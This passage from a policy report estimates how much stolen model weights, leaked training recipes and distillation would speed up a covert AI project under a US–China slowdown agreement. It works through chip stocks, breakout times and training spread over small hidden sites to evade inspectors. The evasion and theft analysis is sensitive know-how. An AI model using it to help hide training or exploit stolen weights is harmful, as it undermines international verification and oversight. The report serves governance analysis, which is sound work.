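How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. When researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models, the students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI found so large a difference suspicious and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the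 training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and calls its evidence patchy.

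Distilled models also get worse as they get smaller. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and scores 71.5 percent on GPQA. Models distilled from it with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1, 49.1 and 33.8 percent, respectively. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers aimed at, particularly on tasks that need a lot of stored knowledge. Models seem to need their own trial and error to get good at long tasks in realistic software environments, so the developer of a distilled model still has to pay for reinforcement learning.

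Distillation makes each FLOP in the student's training run go further, so its benefit depends on the size of that run. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a fourfold gain in efficiency would give a project the equivalent of 4×10^24 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the 1.5×10^28 in the example. Stolen weights give the thief the benefit of compute it never had. A victim can also cut off distillation by closing accounts or keeping its best model for selected customers, but it can't take back stolen weights.

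Chinese developers use this method widely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. These describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies obtained at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese companies gained this way from what their own engineers achieved.

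### How far Chinese and open models trail

According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That comparison ends around the beginning of 2026. Later estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

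DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with models only two months old. CAISI's suite included tests that developers could not have trained on. In one of them, PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent.

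CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model, released openly in June, level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking tasks. That puts it six months behind on general ability and four on hacking. On coding, Z.ai had placed its model between two later versions of Opus. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap for open models of four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

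Then Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought Kimi K3 had overturned the accepted view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But British and American government testers put the model well below the newest American ones at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

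SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 163. In Epoch AI's open-weight comparison, a gap of 8 points corresponded to four months, so 5 points would be about two and a half months. The lag was probably longer in the abilities that matter for an agreement, because the index draws on many public benchmarks and the hidden tests have repeatedly shown wider gaps.

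Other figures are harder to use. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who in June put the US lead at six to nine months, but it also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the lead largely gone. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. A percentage like that can't be turned into months. The gap also varies by test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind on the mathematics test and 34 behind on PortBench.

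All of these comparisons cover publicly available models. A thief inside a leading company would take its newest internal model, which may be months ahead of anything the company has released, so the public lag understates what the theft is worth.

### From a lag to a multiple

An analyst can convert a lag into a ratio of effective compute by assuming how fast the leaders' effective compute grows. Estimates of growth in training FLOP range from four- to fivefold a year. Using 4.3 for training FLOP and 2.7 for A gives 4.3 × 2.7 = 11.6-fold growth a year, a common assumption before 2026. At that rate, if a Chinese model is seven months behind, the leaders have 11.6^(7/12), or about 4.2, times its effective compute.

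This figure is uncertain even on the older data. The same calculation gives 3.3 to 6.9 across Ho and colleagues' interval for A. Newer data raise it. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024, and METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown 40 percent faster since October 2024. If each step in capability still takes the same multiple of effective compute, the yearly factor of 11.6 becomes 11.6^1.9, or about 105, on Epoch AI's measure and 11.6^1.4, or about 31, on METR's.

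| Lag | Growth of 11.6-fold a year | 31-fold | 105-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 7 months | 4.2 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 14 months | 17 | 55 | 230 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Capability growth sped up just as companies turned to reinforcement learning, and a model that improves that way may need much less extra compute per step than one that improves through larger pretraining. OpenAI's loss record doesn't provide a yearly factor to replace them. Shorter lags and faster growth tend to offset each other: four months at the fastest rate gives a factor of 4.7, close to the old result for seven months at the old rate. "About fourfold" is still a defensible figure for an open baseline model, with a range of roughly two to fifteen.

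The head start varies much less when measured in FLOP. If the stolen model counts as 1.5×10^28 FLOP, the thief saves 8.4×10^27 when the baseline model is 2.3 times behind and 1.4×10^28 when it is 15 times behind. Subtracting the baseline model makes little difference once it is more than a few months old, but a large difference when the two models are close. At a lag of one month and the old growth rate, the saving falls to 2.8×10^27 FLOP, less than a fifth of the stolen model's total.

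The thief's baseline model can also fall further behind. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.ai had missed the planned release of its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad, which a US rule has restricted since November 19. If the longer interval added six months to a seven-month lag, the multiple would rise from 4.2 to 14 at the old growth rate. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues for closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation, and estimates that doing both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial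 interest in both measures. With a lead of that size, a stolen model would represent 12 to 135 times the effective compute of the thief's baseline model at the old rate, so the same policies would increase the reward for stealing weights.

The size of the lag also depends on how fast the leader is moving. In a December 1 post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the Chinese capability that comes from domestic chips, talent and data from the capability that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A measured lag of seven months combines the two sources, and an agreement could affect each differently. For example, if American companies withdrew their models from public use, the distilled capability would stop growing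 while the domestic capability kept growing.

### How much leaks under three secrecy regimes

Stealing weights is only one way a covert project can benefit from other people's work. In August 2026 Romeo Dean, who co-wrote a plan for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, estimated how much of the progress made under such an agreement would reach covert projects in each of three regimes. Under total research transparency, companies publish all their training code and algorithms but keep weights and some data secret. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary, and only approved reports leave it. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay inside the boundary for long periods with almost no communication out.

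| Regime | Algorithms and data, "defended" | Weights defended | Total leaked, as published | Total if the first column really meant "defended" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 22% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 27% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 43% |

Dean assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which the weights represent. The first column is mislabeled and gives the share of algorithmic progress that leaks, not the share defended. If 67 percent of algorithmic progress and 10 percent of the weights leak, the total is 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 = 38.5 percent, which matches the published figure, and the other two rows work out the same way. If the column gave the share defended, the strictest regime would leak the most, as the last column shows. Dean's colleagues list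 the same three numbers elsewhere as the share that leaks. Under full transparency, the share is 67 percent rather than 100 because some of the progress lies in large datasets, which never leave the data centers.

The even split between algorithms and compute is a guess. At the growth rates behind the 11.6-fold figure, algorithms account for about 41 percent of progress on a log scale, and the three totals fall to 33, 20 and 6 percent. The plan is for most progress to come from added compute, which would lower the totals further.

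Counting stolen weights as part of the compute half is a more serious problem, because a trained model also contains the algorithmic progress. Suppose that under the agreement training FLOP and algorithmic efficiency each grow 100-fold, so the best model has 10,000 times the effective compute of the best model at the start. A thief who gets that model's weights gets the full 10,000-fold gain. Under algorithmic security, the thief's gain by the table's method would be the compute half plus 14 percent of the algorithmic half. That is 57 percent of the growth on a log scale, or about 190-fold, which is too low by a factor of about 52.

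The ratio A_victim / A_thief in the price formula is how many times more efficient the victim's training recipe is than the thief's. A thief who knows only 14 percent of the new algorithms has a recipe 52 times less efficient, so it would need 52 times the victim's FLOP to reproduce the stolen model. Under total transparency, it would need only 4.6 times as much. Keeping algorithms secret therefore makes a stolen file more valuable, but algorithmic security also makes theft much less likely. If "90 percent defended" means a one-in-ten chance that the weights get out, the thief's expected saving is 0.46 times the victim's training FLOP under total transparency, 0.11 times under filtered transparency and 0.05 times under algorithmic security.

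The mistake hardly changes Dean's totals on average. Crediting a successful thief with all of the progress, and everyone else with only the leaked algorithms, gives 40, 24 and 7 percent. But no actual covert project would have the average amount. Under total transparency, a project would have a 90 percent chance of having about a third of the progress and a 10 percent chance of having all of it up to the date of the theft. Inspectors preparing for a breakout need to plan for the second case, which the 38 percent figure doesn't show.

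The division into halves works better for the next model the thief trains. The stolen weights don't improve the thief's recipe, so the thief has only the algorithms that leaked and whatever it can discover itself. Under algorithmic security, a project that stole the best model would start its next training run with a recipe 52 times less efficient than the victim's, unless it could use the stolen model to close the gap.

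## From effective compute to months on a given chip stock

Analysts convert FLOP into time in two ways. Some divide the FLOP by the rate at which a project's chips can perform them, so 1.5×10^28 FLOP takes about two weeks on 30 million AI chips and about twelve years on 100,000. Others estimate how long AI developers would take to grow by the missing factor at their recent pace. The results can differ by years because the methods make different assumptions about the chips a project will have.

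### Dividing the work by the speed of the chips

The division looks like this:

months = F / (N × s × u × f × 2.63 million)

F is the number of FLOP the project still has to perform, N is its chip stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), and s is the speed of one H100 in FLOP per second. Utilization, u, is the fraction of that speed the chips reach on useful work, and f is the share of the chips the project gives to the run. A month has about 2.63 million seconds.

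The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country has 5 million H100e and puts all of them on one training run, so f is 1. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. Utilization is 40 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and other chips. The country can then perform about 5.3×10^27 FLOP a month. It wants to match the model from the preceding section, which the victim trained with 5×10^27 FLOP. With its own recipe, the country would need three times as much, 1.5×10^28 FLOP.

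Without theft, matching the model takes 2.9 months. If the country steals the victim's recipe but not the weights, it needs only 5×10^27 FLOP, which takes 0.95 months. If it steals the weights, it has nothing left to train. The table extends the calculation to more ambitious targets, measured in multiples of the stolen model's effective compute. The table assumes the country can continue training the stolen model from where the victim stopped, which is doubtful in practice.

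| Target, relative to the stolen model | No theft | Weights only | Recipe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.9 months | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 28.5 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 times | 285 | 282 | 95 | 94 |

The weights save 2.9 months in every row, because they replace a fixed amount of work. The recipe cuts the time by two thirds in every row, so it saves more months when the target is higher. A thief should therefore prefer the weights if they want a model as good as the stolen one or slightly better, and the recipe if they want a much better one.

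The crossover depends on how much better the victim's recipe is. If it is r times as efficient as the thief's, weights and recipe save the same time when the target has r/(r − 1) times the stolen model's effective compute. With r at 3, that is 1.5 times. If the victim's recipe is only 20 percent more efficient, the weights save more time for any target up to six times the stolen model's effective compute. Under the strictest secrecy regime in the preceding section, where the victim's recipe was 52 times as efficient, the recipe saves more time for any target more than 2 percent above the stolen model's effective compute.

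All of these times are inversely proportional to the chip stock. On 500,000 H100e, matching the model takes 28.5 months. Reaching ten times its effective compute takes 285 months (nearly 24 years) without the stolen weights and 257 months with them. The weights therefore save more time for a thief with fewer chips: 28.5 months on this stock, compared with 2.9 months on the larger one.

The speed and utilization figures are as open to question as the chip count. Many developers now train with 8-bit numbers, and the times given earlier for the draft agreement assumed this along with 50 percent utilization. Under those assumptions, each chip is 2.5 times as productive as in this example, and matching the model takes 1.1 months instead of 2.9.

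### Reading the time off a trend

The alternative is to treat the gap as a delay. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a gap of a given size takes this long to close:

months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(g)

The preceding section used growth of 11.6-fold a year, which equals 4.1-fold growth in training compute multiplied by 2.83-fold growth from algorithms. The next table shows how long a tenfold gap takes to close under this and other assumptions.

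| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Months to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms, older trends | 11.6 times | 11 |
| Compute only | 4.1 times | 20 |
| Algorithms only | 2.83 times | 27 |
| Both, adjusted to METR's task-length trend | 31 times | 8 |
| Both, adjusted to Epoch AI's capability index | 105 times | 6 |

A growth trend converts a compute gap to time with a logarithm, so large gaps look much smaller than they do when FLOP is divided by the speed of a fixed chip stock. A hundredfold gap takes twice as long to close as a tenfold one on any exponential trend, but a hundred times the FLOP takes ten times as long as ten times the FLOP when the chips are fixed. The trend measures how far apart in time two developers would pass the same level if both kept growing at the usual rate, not how long a training run lasts.

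In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander made this kind of conversion in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that America has ten times as much total FLOP available as China, and equates this to a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. He doesn't derive the one to two years, but this report's table gives about the same range, from 11 months if compute grows and algorithms improve, to 20 months if only compute grows. He also assumes that most algorithmic advances soon spread or leak to the other country. If they do, the two countries' algorithms are about equally good, and the ratio of their total FLOP is also the ratio of their effective compute.

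Alexander uses the conversion mainly to argue that safety rules would barely shorten America's lead. If the rules added one or two percent to the cost of training, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.8-fold, which on the older trend shortens the lead by three days. Chip exports would affect the lead far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales. On the same trend, these ratios correspond to leads of 17, 11 and 3 months.

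The equivalence with model generations is weaker. If a tenfold advantage is worth half to one generation, a full generation is worth 10 to 100 times the compute. Alexander's example of a generation is GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took only about three times as many FLOP to train as GPT-4. The rest of the improvement came from better recipes and post-training.

Dividing compute by chip stock gives a different lead for the same tenfold advantage, depending on how long the leader's run takes. If an American company trains a model in one month, a Chinese company with a tenth of the chips and the same recipe takes ten months and finishes nine months later. If the American run takes four months, the lead is 36 months.

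### A fixed or hidden chip stock

The 11-month figure depends on the trailing party's chip stock growing about as fast as the frontier's. That isn't possible for a country under an agreement that freezes chip numbers, or for a covert project that has to hide every delivery. For both, the right starting point is to divide by the FLOP their chips perform each month, which stays the same however fast the rest of the world is growing.

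But division also leaves something out, because recipes can improve while the chips stay the same. A project facing a very long run does better to wait, improve its recipe and train later. If the recipe becomes 2.83 times as efficient each year, the total time is

w + T / 2.83^w

where w is the wait in years and T is how long the run would take with today's recipe. The total is smallest when the run itself lasts about 11.5 months. In the example, the country with 5 million H100e needed 28.5 months to train a model ten times beyond the stolen one without a theft. If it waits ten months and then trains for eleven and a half, it finishes after 22. A project with 500,000 H100e would wait 37 months and finish after 48.5, instead of the 285 that simple division gives.

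The smaller project finishes 27 months after the larger one, which is the algorithms-only figure in the table of trends. The two methods agree here. For runs shorter than about a year, an analyst should calculate the time by division. For longer runs, each tenfold cut in chips adds at most 27 months instead of multiplying the time by ten.

A small project may not be able to improve its recipe 2.83-fold a year. Testing new methods takes compute, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller algorithmic gains at small scales. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that public progress depends on. With no algorithmic progress, waiting gains nothing and the estimate returns to 285 months. So for a hidden project the two calculations work better as bounds, with full algorithmic progress giving the shortest time and none giving the longest.

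### How many chips the United States and China have

Nobody publishes an audited count of AI chips. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, estimates the number from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of its uncertainty intervals for individual chip types span about a factor of two.

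Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Those shares give about 14 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China at the end of 2025.

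These totals went out of date quickly. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so buyers must have acquired about 13 million of the 20 million that year. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world had about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026, including about 30 million in the United States and about 4 million in China.

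China's own figure is lower. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that the country's "intelligent computing capacity" had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146 percent in a year (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) specified 16-bit numbers when it gave the total for March. If the ministry still counts that way, 2,592 EFLOPS is the rated speed of about 2.6 million H100s.

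Independent estimates are close to that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.7 million H100e by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on the computing that China's AI companies seem to need, gives 2.8 million. It is a weak check on the first because, by ChinaTalk's account, it involves much more guesswork.

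Smuggled chips are the largest unknown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The true number could be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on December 4 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center needs about twice as much power as its chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100e would be higher if some of the chips were newer.

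China's stock in the autumn of 2026 was therefore probably between 2.6 and 4.2 million H100e, and America's was seven to twelve times as large. The next table repeats the example with both figures for China.

| China's chip stock | Match the stolen model, no theft | Ten times further, no theft | With weights only | With recipe only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million H100e | 3.4 months | 34 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
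| 2.6 million H100e | 5.5 months | 55 | 49 | 18 | 16 |

In this example, the United States is the victim and already has the better recipe. With 30 million H100e, it could train the stolen model from scratch in five days and a model ten times larger in seven weeks.

No project has all of a country's chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the largest users in the world, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 7 to 17 percent of the American stock. A Chinese project with a tenth of the official national stock would need 55 months to match the stolen model with its own recipe. In a breakout, a government could order companies to hand over their chips, but it would have to shut down most of the country's AI services, which other governments would notice.

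The ratio of national chip stocks is also a poor guide to the gap between the best models. At the older trend, an American advantage of seven to twelve times corresponds to a lead of 10 to 12 months, but Chinese models trailed by seven months on average up to the start of 2026, and some later estimates are shorter. One explanation, which Lennart Heim of RAND gives in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), is that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with fewer chips can still do one competitive training run. It has less compute left for experiments and for running its models at scale. Distillation also narrows the gap without any change in chip stocks.

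### What the division leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is experiments. It covers only the final training run, so an analyst has to account for experiments by lowering f. If the country in the example needs three quarters of its 5 million H100e for experiments, matching the model takes 11.4 months instead of 2.9, and stealing the weights saves all 11.4 months.

About a fifth of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Counting only the running ones makes every time in the example 25 percent longer. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the ministry's figure of 71.4 percent utilization for the country's computing facilities at the end of June. That rate measures how much of the installed equipment is in use, so it should not replace the 40 percent in the formula, which measures how close a working chip comes to its rated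 speed.

Chinese chips may fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. Heim estimated that a cluster matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more energy and make the work harder to divide. Counting in H100e corrects for a chip's rated speed, but not for the added difficulty of connecting three times as many chips.

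A single run also can't use every chip at once. During training, each change to the weights builds on the one before. More chips let a developer process more text before each change, which makes the change more accurate, but beyond some point the extra accuracy hardly helps and the added chips save little time. Distance between chips also makes it harder to use them in one run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, about 3 percent of the official national stock. Matching the stolen model on that site alone would take nearly 15 years. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and the thief's recipe would need a year there. To reach the times in the table of national stocks, China would have to connect dozens of sites into one run with little loss of efficiency.

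#### Chip stocks that grow

All the divisions so far assume that the number of chips stays the same. If the stock grows by a factor of G each year and the project can use new chips as they arrive, a run that would take T years on today's chips takes

ln(1 + T × ln G) / ln G

China's official capacity grew 2.46-fold in the year to September. If it kept growing at that rate, training a model with ten times the effective compute of the stolen one would take 22 months on the official stock instead of 55. Starting from the stolen weights would cut that to 21 months. The theft removes the same amount of work in both cases, but with growth it saves just over one month instead of 5.5, because the larger chip stock late in the run would have done that work quickly.

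The growth may slow. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a ministry target that is less than four times the capacity in September. Reaching it at the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 37 percent a year. At that rate the same model would take 34 months, or 32 with the stolen weights. A pause that stops chip deliveries therefore lengthens the breakout for a thief with a distant target and increases the number of months the weights save.

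#### Training spread over small sites

A violator who wants to hide might divide its chips among sites too small for inspectors to find. Rahman (2026) simulates this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* for a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100e, the limit in the draft agreement. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and each run may last up to two years. Rahman, like Scher and colleagues, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

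In this kind of training, each site holds its own copy of the model and trains it on different text. After a number of steps, the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. The simulation applies a single discount to the compute for the losses this causes. Most of the loss comes from averaging, because the copies move in different directions as they train and the average of two good changes can be worse than either. The developer keeps about 80 percent of the compute with two sites and 15 percent with 625.

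Another factor accounts for limited memory. A small site can't hold a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on far more text than is efficient for its size. The table gives the product of the two factors, which is the share of the computation that contributes to the finished model's quality.

| FLOP target | Sites | Share kept after communication losses | Share kept after memory limits | Combined | Hardware cost |
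|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 98% | 78% | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 63% | 23% | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 21% | 8% | $3.8 billion |

(In the last row, pairs of sites share one larger model, which reduces the communication losses.)

A violator could therefore exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP with two small sites and very little money. Rahman concludes that inspectors need additional tools, including limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. Hiding would slow training much more at the scale of the example. If the 8 percent in the last row applied to a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, matching the stolen model would take about 28 years instead of 28.5 months. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because the example's model needs at least fifty times the compute in that row and no published experiment comes near that scale.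 Rahman's extrapolations are mostly pessimistic about efficiency, and the methods are improving.

### Setting limits by breakout time

Most proposals for limiting AI set a cap, such as a maximum size for training runs or clusters. The cap then determines the breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach dangerous abilities. A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, is modeled on the Iran deal and starts from the breakout time instead. Governments would choose a minimum breakout time and allow only models and chip stocks from which breakout would take at least that long.

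The proposal sets the minimum at two to three years. It counts an AI as dangerous if the AI can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. It sets such a long target because estimates of AI progress are less reliable than estimates of uranium enrichment, and governments need about a year to respond. If a three-year target turned out to be one year, governments would still have time to act, whereas the same error on a one-year target would leave them only four months.

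Governments could reach the target by restricting models, chips or both. The author suggests that a pause which allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips per developer might have the same breakout time as one which allowed a weaker model, Claude Fable 5, and twice as many chips. Whether it would depends on how close the models are to the dangerous level, because breakout time is proportional to the effective compute still missing divided by the number of chips. Suppose the stronger model has 60 units of effective compute and the weaker one has 20. If the dangerous level is 100 units, the models are 40 and 80 units short, so the weaker model allows twice the chips. If the dangerous level is 1,000 units, they are 940 and 980 units short, and the weaker model allows only 4 percent more chips.

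The author would probably object that this treats a model only as stored work. Like Scher and colleagues, the author expects strong models to speed up work on their successors, so that the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than the fifth before it. If that is right, the permitted model also affects how fast the violator's recipe improves, and allowing a stronger one loses more time than the division suggests, even for a distant target. How much more depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can yet measure well.

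The proposal would move the starting point back by deleting existing weights, at a minimum those of GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models at the time, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Deletion would also end distillation from those models, which the author thinks Chinese companies depend on heavily. It cannot move the starting point further back than the best open-weight model, which the author places six to eight months behind the leaders, and it helps against theft only if governments delete a model before someone steals it.

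The author estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates of progress, which include rapid growth in chips. That is less than the target. On the older trends, a tenfold gain takes 11 months when compute and algorithms both grow and 27 months when only algorithms do, so a freeze on chips alone would stretch one to two years to between two and a half and nearly five. That would meet the target without deleting anything, provided the violator's training runs were no larger than those behind the estimate. A government that seized its whole national chip stock for one run would break that condition immediately.

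The limits would also change over time. In one example, someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient, and the authority in charge of the pause orders developers to delete the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released a powerful model openly, the authority would lower the number of chips each developer may hold.

A theft calls for the same kind of adjustment, and its size depends on what the thief took. Suppose the forbidden level is ten times the stolen model's effective compute, and a violator has both the weights and the recipe from the example. A breakout time of two years then requires limiting the violator's whole stock to about 1.8 million H100e, and three years requires 1.2 million. Both limits are below even the official figure for China's current stock. If the violator has only the weights, the limits rise to about 5.3 million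 and 3.6 million. If the stolen model is already at the forbidden level, limiting training chips gives the other governments no time.

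## Post-training and further training from stolen weights

The breakout times calculated so far assume that stolen weights save a thief the same amount of work however ambitious the target is. That requires the thief to be able to continue pretraining the stolen model from where the victim stopped. This can work for a small improvement, but for a large one a developer has to start again from random weights, and the stolen weights then save almost no compute. However, a short stretch of post-training uses few FLOP and can add a great deal of ability, so a hidden project with few chips may get much further than its compute suggests.

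### When a thief has to start again

A weights file fixes a model's size and design. The thief can keep training the model, but DeepMind's 2022 loss formula implies a limit to the gains. More pretraining adds data (D), which shrinks the error term b/D^β. The number of weights (N) stays the same, so the error term a/N^α remains however long the thief trains.

DeepMind's researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If the victim split its compute between size and data in the best way, about 45 percent of the loss above the floor, L₀, comes from the model's limited size and 55 percent from its limited data. A thief who trains the model until it has seen k times as many tokens lowers the loss above L₀ to this share of its old value:

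0.45 + 0.55 / k^0.28

A developer who trains a new, larger model with m times the stolen model's training compute lowers the reducible loss to 1/m^0.154 of the stolen model's, where the exponent is αβ/(α + β). The table compares the compute needed to reach the same loss by training the stolen model further or by training a new, larger one, in units of the stolen model's training compute.

| Target, relative to the stolen model's effective compute | Cost of continuing the stolen model | Cost of a new model | Saved by the weights |
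|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 times | 2.3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 15 | 10 | Nothing |
| 100 times | About 10,000 | 100 | Nothing |

Further training the stolen model and training a larger one from scratch take the same compute when the target is about 4.7 times the stolen model's effective compute. Above that, the thief does better to train the larger model. In the example with 5 million H100e, the weights saved 2.9 months at every target. By this calculation, they save about two months when the target is three times the stolen model's effective compute and nothing when it is ten times.

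The real crossover probably comes sooner. The thief needs fresh text, because a model learns less from text it has already seen, and the victim has probably used much of the best text. Developers also often make their models smaller than the formula recommends, since small models are cheaper to run, and such a model gains less from more data. Further pretraining would also partly undo a finished model's post-training, unless the thief also took a copy from before that stage.

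A thief with a better network design has another reason to train a new model from scratch, because the stolen weights don't fit a new design. If the new recipe needs 2.7 times less compute, which is a year's progress at the median rate, a new model with three times the stolen model's effective compute would take 1.1 times the stolen model's training compute instead of 3 times. That is less than half the compute needed to continue training the stolen model. Better data would help whether the thief starts again or continues.

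Instead of starting again, a thief can enlarge the stolen model, for example by duplicating some of its layers, and then train it further. The Korean company Upstage did this in 2023 to build SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion weights, from a model with 7 billion. That was a small step from a small model, so it is weak evidence about tenfold steps from models with a trillion weights. A thief who does start again can still use the stolen model to filter training text, write code or supply answers for distillation, so the stolen weights keep some value that the table leaves out.

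Developers continue from existing weights for long periods, though mostly through post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. It pretrained Kimi K2.5 further on a mixture dominated by code, then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor also tried three amounts of extra pretraining on a smaller open model, and more pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). A thief could further train a stolen model in the same way. However, Cursor was specializing a model in one field, which is much easier than turning it into the next generation of general model.

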